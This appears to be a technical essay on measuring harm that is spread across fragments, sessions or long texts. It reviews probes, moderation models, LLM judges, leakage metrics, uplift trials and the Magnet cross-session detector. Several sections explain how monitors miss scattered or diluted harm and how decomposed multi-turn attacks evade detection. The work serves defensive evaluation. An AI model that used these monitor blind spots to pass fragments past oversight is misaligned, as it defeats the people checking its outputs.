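A weighted average of the parts' scores can't exceed the highest of them, whatever the weights. Corll (2026) proves in *Peak + Accumulation* that if every turn of a conversation has the same score, the weights cancel and the average equals that score, so forty such turns score no higher than four.

Corll's alternative scores each message by matching it against lists of suspicious phrases, then starts from the highest score. It adds 0.45 times the share of messages that match any phrase, and 0.15 for each kind of suspicious phrase beyond the first. It also adds bonuses for steadily rising scores and repeated requests. Four messages that each score 0.5 average 0.5, but this formula gives them 0.95, which is above the blocking threshold of 0.7.

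The system caught 90.8% of 588 attack conversations and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless ones. Corll built nearly all the attacks from suspicious sentences in the categories the system looks for, so real attacks would probably be harder to catch. The system caught nothing on two other datasets, where the messages had innocuous wording.

The results also depend heavily on the hand-set numbers. Raising the persistence factor from 0.375 to 0.4 increased the share of attacks caught from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a group of conversations with a highest score of 0.3 then reached exactly 0.7. The formula also uses the share of matching messages, not their number, so four matches in four messages get the same persistence bonus as twenty in twenty.

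### Why part-scores are not enough

Two texts can have identical part-scores even though only one contains parts that fit together. Suppose one text contains both shares of the secret port's number, and another contains one share of that number and one share of an unrelated secret, such as a locker code. Each of the four shares rightly scores zero when read alone.

Both parts of each text score zero, so any formula that uses only the part-scores must give the two texts the same result, even though the first reveals the port and the second reveals nothing. Adding the length of the text or the order of the parts to the formula wouldn't help, because those can be identical too.

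The same thing happens with parts that do reveal something. Each of the four supply notes, read alone, raises the chance of naming the right port from 6.25% to 12.5%, and so would each of four orders for coats, gloves, boots and blankets. Together, the supply notes identify the port, but the four orders leave the chance at 12.5% because they all rule out the same eight ports. Adding up the separate gains would give both sets the same total.

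If a grader records what each part reveals as well as its score, the findings can be combined correctly. For example, the grader might note that one part "rules out the warm ports" and another "rules out the eastern ports". If the grader records only a score of 0.0625 for each, the scores can't be combined correctly and someone has to read the parts together.

Separate scores for the parts can still be adequate when the harm doesn't depend on how the parts fit together. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a model scored each exchange in mental-health conversations separately, and the average closely tracked the score for the full conversation. A chatbot that handles such a conversation badly may well give many bad replies. The research team acknowledged that the separate scores couldn't show how earlier context changed a reply's meaning.

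### How Anthropic's probes score an unfinished answer

A classifier that runs while a model is writing has to make a new classification after every token. The probes that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 were trained on labels for whole exchanges, which showed whether an exchange was harmful but not where the harm began.

The basic probe multiplies the numbers in the model's internal activity by learned weights and adds up the products. The result is a logit, which is positive if the probe predicts harm, negative if it predicts no harm, and zero at even odds. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to how such a probe learns.

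They first averaged the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens, or roughly a dozen words:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

A single token with an unusually high logit is then less likely to get a whole exchange flagged. Once the system is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the window, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

The second change was to how much each position in the text counts during training. Every position has a loss, which measures how far the probe's prediction there was from the label for the exchange. Instead of counting all the losses equally, the team multiplied each one by a softmax weight:

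wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / (the sum of exp(z̄) over all positions)

If three positions have smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 2, their weights are about 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995, so nearly all the training signal comes from the third position, where the probe most strongly predicts harm.

Softmax weights help because a harmful exchange can have a harmless opening. Suppose two exchanges start with the same page about keeping bees alive through the winter, but only one goes on to something dangerous. With equal weights, the two labels pull the probe's predictions for that page in opposite directions, so it ends up giving the page a 50% probability of harm. With softmax weights, a low score on the opening of the dangerous exchange adds almost nothing to the training loss, so the probe can learn that the page is harmless. A confident prediction of harm in the harmless exchange gets a large weight, so training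 corrects it, which matters because a single false alarm stops the whole answer.

This also seems right for aggregate harm. The canal toll may complete the set of clues, but the earlier order for coats still isn't harmful by itself. A monitor that learned to flag the coat order would raise the kind of early alarm that Pramod and colleagues counted as mistimed.

The team tested the two changes on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work had not gone into the training data. They set every probe to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations. Either change alone reduced the number of attacks the probe let through, and the two together reduced it most. A smoothing window of about 16 tokens gave the best results, while no smoothing and much heavier smoothing were both worse.

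The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. The true rate may be higher, because the team counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even if much of the answer had already appeared.

### What smoothing does to scattered harm

Cunningham and colleagues did not report a test of smoothing on harm scattered far apart, so we have to infer its effect from the formula. Suppose eight tokens in a long answer each have a logit of 8, and every other token has −2. If the eight are next to each other, a 16-token window that contains them all averages (8 × 8 − 8 × 2) / 16 = 3, a strong prediction of harm. If they are hundreds of tokens apart, no window contains more than one of them, and the highest average is (8 − 15 × 2) / 16, or about −1.4. Smoothing would hide the evidence in theaggregated score when the tokens are scattered, even though its total strength is the same.

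This inference may not hold for a real probe, because each token's logit is computed from internal activity that depends on everything before that token. When the canal toll appears, that activity might already reflect how the toll fits with the coats, the adaptors and the charts, and the logit might stay high for a whole sentence. Smoothing would then do little damage. The proof about part-scores wouldn't apply either, because the later parts would no longer be scored alone.

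A follow-up by researchers at Anthropic and two universities, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), gives some indirect support for the worry. The researchers trained probes on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows, so that a few alarming words would no longer decide the result, and added a penalty for uneven evidence within an exchange. The complete method increased the share of harmful exchanges caught by 35.55% relative to earlier streaming probes, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

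The penalty was useful only on harmless exchanges. The team left it out for harmful ones because it suppressed real evidence, which could lie in separate places, such as an initial request and a later elaboration. However, requiring eight windows to agree doesn't guarantee that the evidence comes from different places, because the windows overlap and all eight could fall within a single run of 23 tokens.

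### Harm diluted by harmless text

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested several ways of combining token scores on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The prompts were mostly ordinary code, and some also contained a request for help with a cyberattack. The test used users' input, but the same arithmetic applies to a long output. The probes below were trained only on shorter prompts, while the two Gemini models read the whole prompt and gave a verdict.

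| Method | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest token on each of 20 learned scores, added up | 0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens in a row | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% |

Averaging failed much as it did in the worked case with one part at 0.9. The 20-score probe made the opposite error and flagged harmless prompts, probably because a million tokens give so many chances for a false spike. This result is extreme, since a similar probe flagged only about 8% of the harmless prompts.

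Taking the highest average over a short window largely avoids both problems. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced this method for probes, along with an average weighted toward the highest scores. The windowed average still depends on the harmful material being in one place. This is usually true of a cyberattack request, but the harmful material in a set of supply notes may be spread out.

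The maximum's advantage over the average can also grow with answer length in other tasks. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study on detecting false statements, found that this advantage grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points of AUC on one model when the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens.

Dilution can occur even when a moderation model reads the whole text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 moderation models on short harmful and harmless samples placed inside neutral Wikipedia text, counting strict and loose settings of the same model separately. On average, the models caught 76% of the harmful samples at 256 words but only 25% at 32,768 words. Their accuracy on harmless samples hardly changed, so they were mostly missing harm rather than guessing more often.

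To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, a control test filled the same space with copies of the harmful sample. The share caught then fell from 85% to 67.5%, a drop of about 18 points instead of 51. Dilution therefore seems to cause most of the loss, although the repeated copies also gave the models more chances to find the harm.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b fell only from 84% to 69%, while WildGuard fell from 86% to 14% at just 4,096 words. A researcher who uses WildGuard to label long answers could therefore record many harmful ones as safe.

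Chen, Wu and Hu recovered much of the performance that models lost on long texts by adding a second check. If a model judged a full text safe, it then read the text in separate pieces of 64 to 512 words, and the system flagged the text if any piece was judged harmful. On the longest texts, this raised the average F1 of six models from about 40% to 79%. It helped little with models that already handled long texts well.

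The method is a version of the highest-score rule and has the same limitation. It finds a harmful paragraph in a long book, but if the coats and the canal toll end up in different pieces, the second reading never combines them. It can also increase false alarms. A text of 32,768 words makes 64 pieces of 512 words, so a model that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces independently would flag 47% of harmless texts of that length. The higher F1 scores suggest that the actual increase in false alarms was much smaller in these tests.

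### One turn, several turns or the whole conversation

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta and Masoudi, September 2026) compared three ways of applying the same detector to a conversation. The detector calculates how the model's parameters would change to make the model begin its answer with "Sure", then compares that change with the one typical of unsafe requests. The study applied the detector only to users' turns, in 537 attack conversations written by people and 2,000 real conversations of similar length that served as harmless examples.

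| What the detector scored | AUC on Llama 3.1 8B | AUC on Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single turn | 0.810 | 0.561 |
| Highest window of three turns | 0.761 | 0.573 |
| Full history at once | 0.738 | 0.591 |

On Llama, more context made the detector worse. The gap was larger in conversations with at least seven user turns, where using the highest single-turn score reached 0.862 and using the full history reached 0.741. Sheta and Masoudi attribute this to dilution, in which the extra turns pull the calculated change away from the unsafe direction. On Qwen, more context gave better results, but every result was close to chance, so this is weak evidence that more context helps.

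The detector did worst on 149 successful attack conversations that an automated system had built up gradually. On Llama, scoring by the highest single turn gave an AUC of 0.50. The three-turn window gave 0.31 and the full history 0.32, so both tended to rank ordinary conversations as more dangerous than the attacks. These attacks are the closest to a set of fragments, because their user turns mostly look harmless and the harmful content usually appears in the model's replies, which the detector does not read.

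These results are compatible with the finding by Pramod and colleagues that monitors separated harmful from harmless transcripts better with the full history. Their monitors were language models that also read the agent's messages and could reason about how one step led to another. A detector that mixes all the turns into a single calculation can't do that, so giving it more turns may only add noise.

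The results also depended heavily on the choice of harmless examples. When these were short, polished conversations written by a model, the three-turn window reached an AUC of 0.98. When Sheta and Masoudi applied the threshold chosen on those conversations to real harmless ones, it flagged 91% of them. A combining rule that performs well on tidy test data may therefore be unusable on real conversations.

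### How well model judges read long texts

If the scores of the parts can't show how the parts fit together, a judge has to read the whole text, and the result depends on how well the judge handles long texts. Small models handle them poorly. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to pick out the harmful sentences in texts of 600 to 6,000 tokens. The models found a smaller share of these sentences as the texts grew longer, and missed implicit harm more often than explicit harm. They were generally best at finding harmful sentences near the beginning.

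When Llama-3-8B read sentences from a hate-speech dataset one at a time, it flagged 71% of them, though only 38% were labeled harmful. When it read many sentences together, it estimated the number of harmful ones more accurately but still often chose the wrong ones. A grader therefore can't rely on an accurate total to find where the harm is.

Length can affect larger models much less. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), GPT-5.6 chose the better of two responses to a long context about 81% of the time, whether the context was 4,000 or 64,000 tokens long. A small model built for quick decisions fell from 78% to 44%, though the longest group had only nine items. Good results on short texts aren't enough reason to choose a judge. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions did little better than chance on long ones.

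A judge that gives consistent verdicts may still be inaccurate. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared models' verdicts with expert judgments on outputs that averaged 9,250 tokens, including research reports and creative writing. Across 32 combinations of model and instructions, the average accuracy was 56%, and the best combination reached 67%. Guessing between two outputs would give about 50%. Newer models have since surpassed GPT-5.2 and other judges in the study, so current judges may do better.

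The judges' accuracy generally fell as outputs got longer on three of the six datasets, but not on the others. On some tasks, a clear standard mattered more than length. When the judges had to decide whether a long analysis reached the correct final answer, a reference answer raised their average accuracy from 55% to 82%. Written criteria raised average accuracy from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports, but lowered it on medical reviews.

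The judges could also overrate answers that covered many topics with little substance. One answer of about 12,000 tokens discussed many related topics but spent only a few sentences on the user's actual question. The model judge gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A harm grader could make the same mistake with a long answer that covers every topic near a dangerous one but gives no real help. Some judges also refused to score material about criminal law, which would be a serious problem for a grader that has to read harmful text.

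In most of these tests, a judge finds one harmful passage or compares the quality of whole answers, and neither task requires connecting several harmless passages. A direct test could put the four supply notes many pages apart in one long text, and put the orders for coats, gloves, boots and blankets in the same positions in another. Every note has the same score when read alone, so a judge could reliably rate the first text as more revealing only by using the relation between the notes.

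## Measuring what a reader gains from the parts together

A judge who read both texts to the end might say that the four supply notes reveal more than the four orders for clothing. To say how much more, the judge needs a particular reader, a question, and the correct answer to it. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, proposed a score for this called impermissible information leakage. It compares how strongly the reader believes the correct answer before and after reading:

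leakage = final belief × log₂(final belief ÷ initial belief)

Both beliefs are probabilities, and the answer is impermissible in the sense that the reader isn't meant to learn it. With a base-2 logarithm the score is in bits, and the logarithm rises by one each time the reader's belief doubles. A reader who starts with sixteen equally likely ports gets these results:

| What the reader gets | Final belief in the right port | Leakage in bits |
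|---|---|---|
| One supply note | 1/8 | 1/8 × log₂ 2 = 0.125 |
| Two supply notes | 1/4 | 1/4 × log₂ 4 = 0.5 |
| Three supply notes | 1/2 | 1/2 × log₂ 8 = 1.5 |
| All four supply notes | 1 | 1 × log₂ 16 = 4 |
| Four orders for coats, gloves, boots and blankets | 1/8 | 1/8 × log₂ 2 = 0.125 |
| One share of the secret number | 1/16 | 1/16 × log₂ 1 = 0 |
| Both shares | 1 | 1 × log₂ 16 = 4 |

A grader who scores the four supply notes separately and adds the results gets 4 × 0.125 = 0.5 bits, an eighth of what the notes leak together. The clothing orders also add up to 0.5 bits when scored separately, but that is four times what they leak together.

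The grader has to score the whole set of notes at once, against what the reader believed at the start. Scoring each note for a reader who already has the earlier ones gives 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, or 1.875 bits in total. This understates the gain because the formula multiplies the early gains by the low probabilities the reader assigned at the time.

In the experiments, small language models stood in for the reader. The team measured a small model's belief as the probability it gave to the correct option of a multiple-choice question, before and after it read a larger model's answers. On average, the small models learned more from the larger model's answers to related questions than from attempts to get it to answer the forbidden question itself. This measure requires a known correct answer and a short list of options, which real chatbot output rarely provides.

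### Why final belief counts twice

The logarithm alone would give the same value, about 3.17 bits, for a rise in belief from 0.1 to 0.9 as for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold. But someone who is still more than 99% likely to be wrong can do little with that belief. Glukhov and colleagues therefore multiply the logarithm by the final belief, which gives 2.85 bits for the larger rise and 0.029 for the smaller.

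This is a reasonable choice, but it gives little weight to gains by a reader who is already fairly sure. When a reader's belief rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the risk of error falls from 10% to 1%, but the leakage is only 0.136 bits, about the same as for a first supply note. If a harmful act is worth attempting only when the person is nearly certain, that score may be too low.

### A limit that covers several answers

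A company that wants to limit leakage has to do so before it knows what a user will ask. Glukhov and colleagues propose a guarantee for this, which they call information censorship. The company specifies a set of readers with different initial beliefs, a number of questions k, and a limit on leakage. The average leakage over the model's possible answers must stay within that limit for every reader in the set, whatever k questions they ask. Only belief in impermissible answers counts, so a reader's becoming certain of a harmless conclusion doesn't count toward the limit.

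Checking every combination of answers is impractical. A thousand possible answers can make more than 41 billion different sets of four. The team therefore proved a bound that starts from single answers. If no single answer leaks more than ε bits to any reader in the set, then:

leakage of k answers ≤ k × ε + dependence between the answers

The last term measures how far the answers depend on one another once the correct answer is fixed. If the correct answer determines all of them, the term is zero, and the team then describes leakage as "additive over interactions".

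The supply notes meet this condition, because the port determines what the ship orders. Each note leaks 0.125 bits to a reader who starts with sixteen possible ports, so the bound for four notes is 0.5 bits, but together they leak 4 bits.

The numbers match if the set of readers includes people who already hold the other notes. Someone with three notes has two possible ports left. The remaining note raises that person's belief in the correct port from 1/2 to 1, which leaks 1 bit, so ε must be at least 1. Four notes at 1 bit each give 4 bits, the same amount that the notes leak together.

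The bound fails without these readers because the proof averages over what the reader expects to be told, while the definition averages over what the model actually answers. Before seeing any notes, the reader thinks there is a 1 in 16 chance that the notes will point to the right port. Averaged that way, one note leaks 1/16 of a bit and four leak 4/16, so the leakage adds up. But this ship has a real destination and the notes about it are true, while the average also includes fifteen voyages that aren't happening.

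A separate problem is that the last step of the proof sums over every possible answer, although the definition counts only the impermissible ones. Suppose there are three equally likely ports and only the first is secret. One note rules out the second port and another rules out the third. With the proof's averaging, each note leaks 1/3 × log₂ 1.5, or about 0.195 bits, so the bound for two is 0.39 bits. Together they leak 1/3 × log₂ 3, or about 0.53 bits, which exceeds the bound.

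Adding readers who hold the other note repairs this case too, but it isn't a complete guarantee for a real ship. Suppose there are sixteen ports again, and each of two notes rules out all but the right port and one wrong port, which differs between the notes. Each note leaks 1.5 bits to a reader who has neither note and 1 bit to a reader who has the other one. Doubling the larger figure gives 3 bits, but the two notes together leak 4.

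A list of readers' beliefs can also leave out what matters most. A reader with one share of the secret number and a reader with neither both give every port a 1 in 16 chance, but the first would learn the number on seeing the other share. The dependence term is meant to cover such cases. A grader would do better to list what each reader already has.

A single fragment therefore has no leakage score of its own. The canal toll leaks 0.125 bits or 1 bit depending on who reads it. A grader who has only the toll should name the reader they assumed, and shouldn't multiply the lower figure by the number of fragments and treat the result as a maximum. Always assuming the worst reader also has a drawback, because every order for coats then counts as a full bit. A grader who has all the fragments can avoid the problem by scoring them together.

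### What a limit costs honest users

Glukhov and colleagues also proved that any such limit restricts what honest users can learn. An honest user's gain from one answer can't exceed the sum of three quantities:

- the limit ε
- whatever the user wants to know that would still be uncertain to someone who knew the answer to the harmful question
- whatever the answer teaches a would-be wrongdoer about permissible conclusions

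Suppose a tailor asks whether the crew needs coats, and every possible destination counts as a secret. Anyone who knew the port would know whether it was cold, so the second quantity is zero. No conclusion about the port is permissible, so the third is zero too. The tailor can therefore learn at most ε bits. A beekeeper who asks the same chatbot about hives loses nothing under this bound, because the answers don't depend on the port.

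The team describes enforcing a limit by replacing some answers with blanks at random. The chance of a real answer is ε, the leakage allowed per answer, divided by the most that any single answer could leak. If the navy wants four answers to leak at most 1 bit in total, and a single answer can leak 1 bit, then ε is 0.25 bits. The chatbot would then give the tailor a blank on three requests out of four, on average.

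For a reader who starts with nothing, this scheme would leak only about 0.24 bits on average, so it is stricter than it needs to be. The reader would still get all four notes one time in 256. A limit on the average leak allows this, but a navy with only one ship might not accept that risk.

The theorem shows that the conflict exists, but not how large it is for a real chatbot. The size depends on how often honest users ask questions that a harmful answer would also settle. Such questions are probably common in chemistry and rare in beekeeping.

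### Misuse uplift and the need for hard questions

Leakage depends on the reader's initial belief, and the small models in those experiments had no other source to consult. Brown and colleagues define misuse uplift using a different baseline, the success rate of a weak, unguarded model working alone. Uplift is how much that rate rises when a strong, guarded model helps. Success means completing the harmful task correctly, so a long, alarming answer with the wrong result counts as a failure.

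Easy questions are useless for this subtraction because they leave the strong model little room to add points. If the weak model already answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly, the strong model can add at most 5 points. If the weak model gets 25 by guessing among four options, the strong model can add up to 75.

To find hard enough questions, Brown and colleagues had a model rewrite existing biology questions to be more harmful, then filtered the results:

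| Filter | Questions left |
|---|---|
| None | 4,800 |
| Several strong, willing models agree on the answer | 4,042 |
| A guarded model refuses | 1,227 |
| Weak models are wrong in at least four of five runs | 50 |

The last filter is the most informative. A model guessing independently among four options would have about a 63% chance of getting at least four out of five attempts wrong. If the weak models had only been guessing, several hundred questions should have passed the filter, but only 4% of the questions did. The weak models could evidently answer most of the questions that the guarded model refused, so a refusal is poor evidence that an answer would have given uplift.

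The surviving questions seem to test real ability. Across ten models, scores on them correlated at 0.94 with general skill in biology, compared with 0.11 for the biology part of WMDP, the older collection they came from. Glukhov and colleagues also drew their questions from WMDP, but kept only those that moderation models flagged. Brown and colleagues object that WMDP is a poor stand-in for knowledge that people can get only in pieces, because Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer than 0.1% of the WMDP questions they were given.

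On the 50 hard questions, weak models gained substantially from strong models' answers to harmless-looking parts. Splitting up questions that the strong model would answer outright lowered accuracy. This suggests that the gain came from the strong model's knowledge and not just from spending more effort on each question.

The test has only 50 questions, so each one is worth 2 percentage points. The team also treated agreement among strong models as proof that an answer was correct, but strong models can share a mistake. Because the filter selected questions that weak models got wrong, the uplift on these 50 is weak evidence of the uplift on an average harmful request.

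### Comparing two outputs without knowing their source

Most outputs have no answer key, but a judge can compare two of them and say which would help more. Liao and colleagues did this in their August 2026 study of help spread across separate sessions. They took 600 harmful goals, 50 from each of 12 fields, and had eight models answer five neutral questions related to each goal. One fixed model, told to add nothing of its own, then combined each set of answers into a single text.

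Four language models served as judges. Each saw the goal and two texts labeled A and B, without the names of the models that wrote them, and either chose the text that gave more practical help or declared a tie. The judges were instructed to reward concrete, relevant detail and fragments that fit together into something usable, and to ignore tone. A model won a comparison if at least three judges preferred its text.

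Larger models generally won more often within the two families of freely available models tested, Qwen and Gemma. Refusals were a less reliable guide, because a partial refusal often still contained something usable. GPT-5.2 completely refused only 1.8% of the neutral questions but partly refused 19.2%. A grader should read the rest of an answer that opens with "I can't help with that."

At least three of the four judges agreed on a winner in 73% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the pair of models. Four people tossing coins would produce such a majority 62.5% of the time, so these figures show less agreement than they seem to. Between Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.2, the judges reached a majority on 80.8% of goals but were unanimous on only 20.5%. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.066, close to none. One judge who consistently disagreed with the other three could produce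 that result, as could four judges who were often unsure. For most other pairs, kappa was still modest, between about 0.3 and 0.43.

The team also had judges score each text separately, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores hardly distinguished the models, because between 69% and 90% of each judge's valid scores were 1. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, averaged 0.85, and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.98. It's hard to believe that their answers were so close in usefulness, so the judges were probably rewarding texts for being specific and confident. Comparing pairs at least forces judges to choose between two specific, confident texts.

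Winning a pairwise comparison doesn't establish uplift, meaning an improvement over the baseline, because one text wins even if both are less useful than an hour in a library. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human ratings to calibrate the judges and didn't compare the results with asking the model directly. A grader could partly address this by using the baseline as text B. For example, the judge could compare a chatbot's combined answers with what a person assembled from an ordinary web search in the same time, without knowing which was which.

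### Trials with people

The most direct way to measure what a reader gains is to give some people the AI, give others only the internet, and compare their results. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, did this with novices on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems that people can solve at a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

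This figure is a ratio, so it could mean a rise from 5% of answers right to about 21%, or from 20% to about 83%. The comparison with experts is easier to interpret. Experts using only the internet attempted four of the eight sets, and novices with AI outperformed them on three of those four.

The models working alone often did better than novices using them, so a grader who asks what an expert could extract from a set of answers may overestimate what a beginner will get from it. A grader could also underestimate what a beginner will get, because a beginner who copies the model's answer may do better than one who tries to improve it.

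A trial like this measures aggregate harm without anyone having to add up fragments, because participants can use everything the model told them over many hours. It doesn't show which answers helped them. It is also far too slow and expensive for grading individual outputs, so it is mainly useful for checking whether cheaper scores are broadly right.

Success on written tasks may not carry over to a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomized trial of whether language models help novices with dual-use laboratory work. The researchers registered the trial in advance, fixed their statistical plan before learning who had been in which group, and had independent assessors judge the results. Uplift can be defined in many ways, and without these precautions a team could choose the definition that suited its data.

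In Active Site's 2025 laboratory study, language models failed to uplift novices. One explanation is that the work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain only by doing it. Another is that the models frequently gave wrong advice, which Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues found when they examined the participants' transcripts for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by SecureBio and RAND. The analysis also found that newer models' advice was more accurate, so the 2025 result may not hold for models in use now.

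Wrong advice does disproportionate damage when a task depends on many parts. Three correct supply notes leak 1.5 bits. If the fourth is wrong, the reader becomes certain of the wrong port, and the leakage about the right one drops to zero. Similarly, suppose a procedure has ten necessary steps. If the advice on each step is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the advice on all ten is right only 35% of the time. If the advice on each step is right 99% of the time, all ten are right 90% of the time. A modest improvement in single answers can therefore greatly improve the whole, and a grader who checks answers one at a time could easily miss it.

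### Whether to subtract what is already public

Leakage, misuse uplift and human trials each subtract a baseline. The leakage formula subtracts what the reader already believed, Brown and colleagues' measure of misuse uplift subtracts what a weak model can do, and human trials subtract what people achieve with the internet. The argument for subtracting a baseline is that harm depends on what the output changes. Otherwise, a grader would blame a guarded model for help the person already had, and the company would refuse many honest users for almost no benefit.

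One argument against subtracting public information note by note is that a person may not have information that is public. Suppose each supply note is in a different public archive. A grader who subtracts each note finds nothing new in the chatbot's answer and scores it at zero. But without the answer, someone who has never visited the archives has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing the port.

This is an objection to subtracting part by part. The grader could instead estimate how far the same person would get in the same time using other sources. If an afternoon of searching would turn up two of the notes, the initial belief is 1/4, and an answer that reveals the port leaks 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which is less than the full 4 but well above zero. This comparison also counts saved effort, which Quist would have left out.

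Equal access to knowledge doesn't always mean equal ability. Brown and colleagues imagine someone who has a copy of a company's model but can run it at only one token per second, while the company's service runs it at a hundred. The service gives that person no new information, but it could still provide considerable uplift on a task that takes a lot of reasoning.

A harder objection is that the measure can miss a leak when every company subtracts what a reader could have learned elsewhere. Suppose two companies' chatbots both reveal all four notes. Each leaks nothing when measured against the other, because the reader could have asked the competitor. Together they leak 4 bits compared with a world that has neither. Both companies can truthfully say that their own chatbot made no difference, even though the port is no longer secret.

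The right baseline therefore depends on who is deciding. A company considering a single answer can't change what its competitors do, so it makes sense to count their chatbots among the alternatives. A regulator or industry body setting a rule for all companies should leave those chatbots out and subtract only what would remain available under the rule, such as libraries and the models people have already downloaded.

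On balance, the arguments favor subtracting what the reader could have found elsewhere, provided that the grader does it once, for the whole output and for a specified reader. The grader should also keep the figure from before the subtraction, as in "4 bits in total, 2 beyond an afternoon of web searching in December 2026". If a better free model appears later, someone can repeat the search and correct the second number, which they couldn't do with "2 bits" alone.

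## Scoring an output by the components it supplies

Graders can use a rubric to identify which components of a harmful task an output supplies. Experts list what a complete result would need, and the grader marks the items that the output supplies. Leakage scores and paired comparisons don't provide this breakdown.

Suppose the task is to bake a loaf of seeded bread, and the rubric lists the right amounts of flour, water, yeast, salt and seeds. A baker's memoir gives the amount of flour in chapter 2, the amount of yeast in chapter 9 and the rest in between. No page reads like a recipe, but a grader using the rubric can tick all five items wherever they appear.

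In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper on Anthropic's earlier safeguard, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) told the grading model to examine the whole answer, whatever its format, and check whether it covered a minimum number of listed topics. The model also had to consider whether an incomplete answer made significant progress. Each tick on such a list identifies a component and where it appears in the text, so a second grader can check it.

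### Half of what an unguarded model supplies

Counting the criteria an answer meets still requires a threshold for harm. Cunningham and colleagues based theirs on a model without safeguards. That model first answered the test question, and language models turned its answers into a rubric for that question. Language models then checked a tester's answer against the rubric, and the answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model. If the unguarded model met twelve criteria, six were enough. In later rounds, testers earned extra for each answer that reached 75%.

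With this rule, nobody has to decide how many criteria make an answer dangerous. It measures how much the safeguards withheld, which is what Anthropic wanted to know. But it doesn't measure how much a person needs to cause harm, and the threshold can change when the model does. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria and an answer meets six. If the unguarded model meets ten, the threshold is five and the answer counts as harmful. If a better unguarded model later meets 18, the threshold rises to nine and the same answer no longer counts as harmful, although it helps a reader as much as before.

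Building the rubric from the unguarded model's own answers also has a drawback, because the rubric may contain that model's mistakes and omit information the model lacks. An expert could correct the rubric before anyone uses it.

### A checklist that follows the user

Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman proposed in August 2026, applies a rubric to everything one user has obtained. Experts write a list of capabilities and record which ones each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model marks each capability as present or absent, based only on the assistant's outputs. Magnet then counts a capability as present for the user if any session supplied it, and flags the user when these capabilities cover a set share of the requirements for any kind of attack.

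For the ship with the secret port, the record might look like this:

| Session | Cold port | Plug type | Western coast | Canal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: winter coats | yes | no | no | no |
| Tuesday: bread recipe | no | no | no | no |
| Wednesday: canal toll, then coats again | yes | no | no | yes |
| Combined | yes | no | no | yes |

The user now has two of the four clues, which would meet a threshold of 50%. The bread recipe and the second question about coats don't change that count. Magnet also ignores what the user claims to want, because Isak and Dressman think a stated purpose is easy to fake, while an output is harder to disguise.

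Magnet was compared with two other detectors on 336 test cases, with the same language model used for all three. One of the other two judged each session separately. The other selected the 20 messages in the user's history most similar to descriptions of known attacks and judged them together.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
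| Magnet | about 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector caught. Isak and Dressman don't state Magnet's precision in their text, but it can be calculated from the other two figures. All the percentages fit exactly if half of the cases were attacks. In that case, Magnet caught 126 of 168 attacks, the compressed history caught 121, and separate sessions caught 75. Looking across sessions clearly helped, but Magnet caught only five more attacks than the compressed history, a difference that could easily be chance.

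The duplication test separates the two more clearly. Isak and Dressman repeated the messages of one session up to 25 times and measured recall on 100 attacks. With no repetition, the compressed history caught 59% and Magnet 73%. At 15 repetitions the compressed history was ahead, 71% to 62%. At 20 and 25 it fell to 44% and 43%, while Magnet caught 66% both times. The compressed history presumably fell because copies had filled most of its 20 places. A repeated item can't change Magnet's combined list, so the variation in Magnet's recall probably comes from the model that fills in the yes-or-no answers.

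Adding harmless sessions made little difference to any of the detectors. Isak and Dressman write in their introduction that the added sessions weakened the compressed history, but in their results section they describe all the detectors as fairly stable. The evidence therefore favors a checklist for histories with many copies, but it is much weaker for histories with ordinary clutter.

The study covers only two kinds of harm, phishing and a simple incendiary device. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that weighting all rubric items equally and setting the success threshold at 50% are conventions. Magnet also can't recognize a plan that nobody has listed. The test attacks were of kinds the experts had already broken down, so the 75% figure doesn't measure performance on new kinds.

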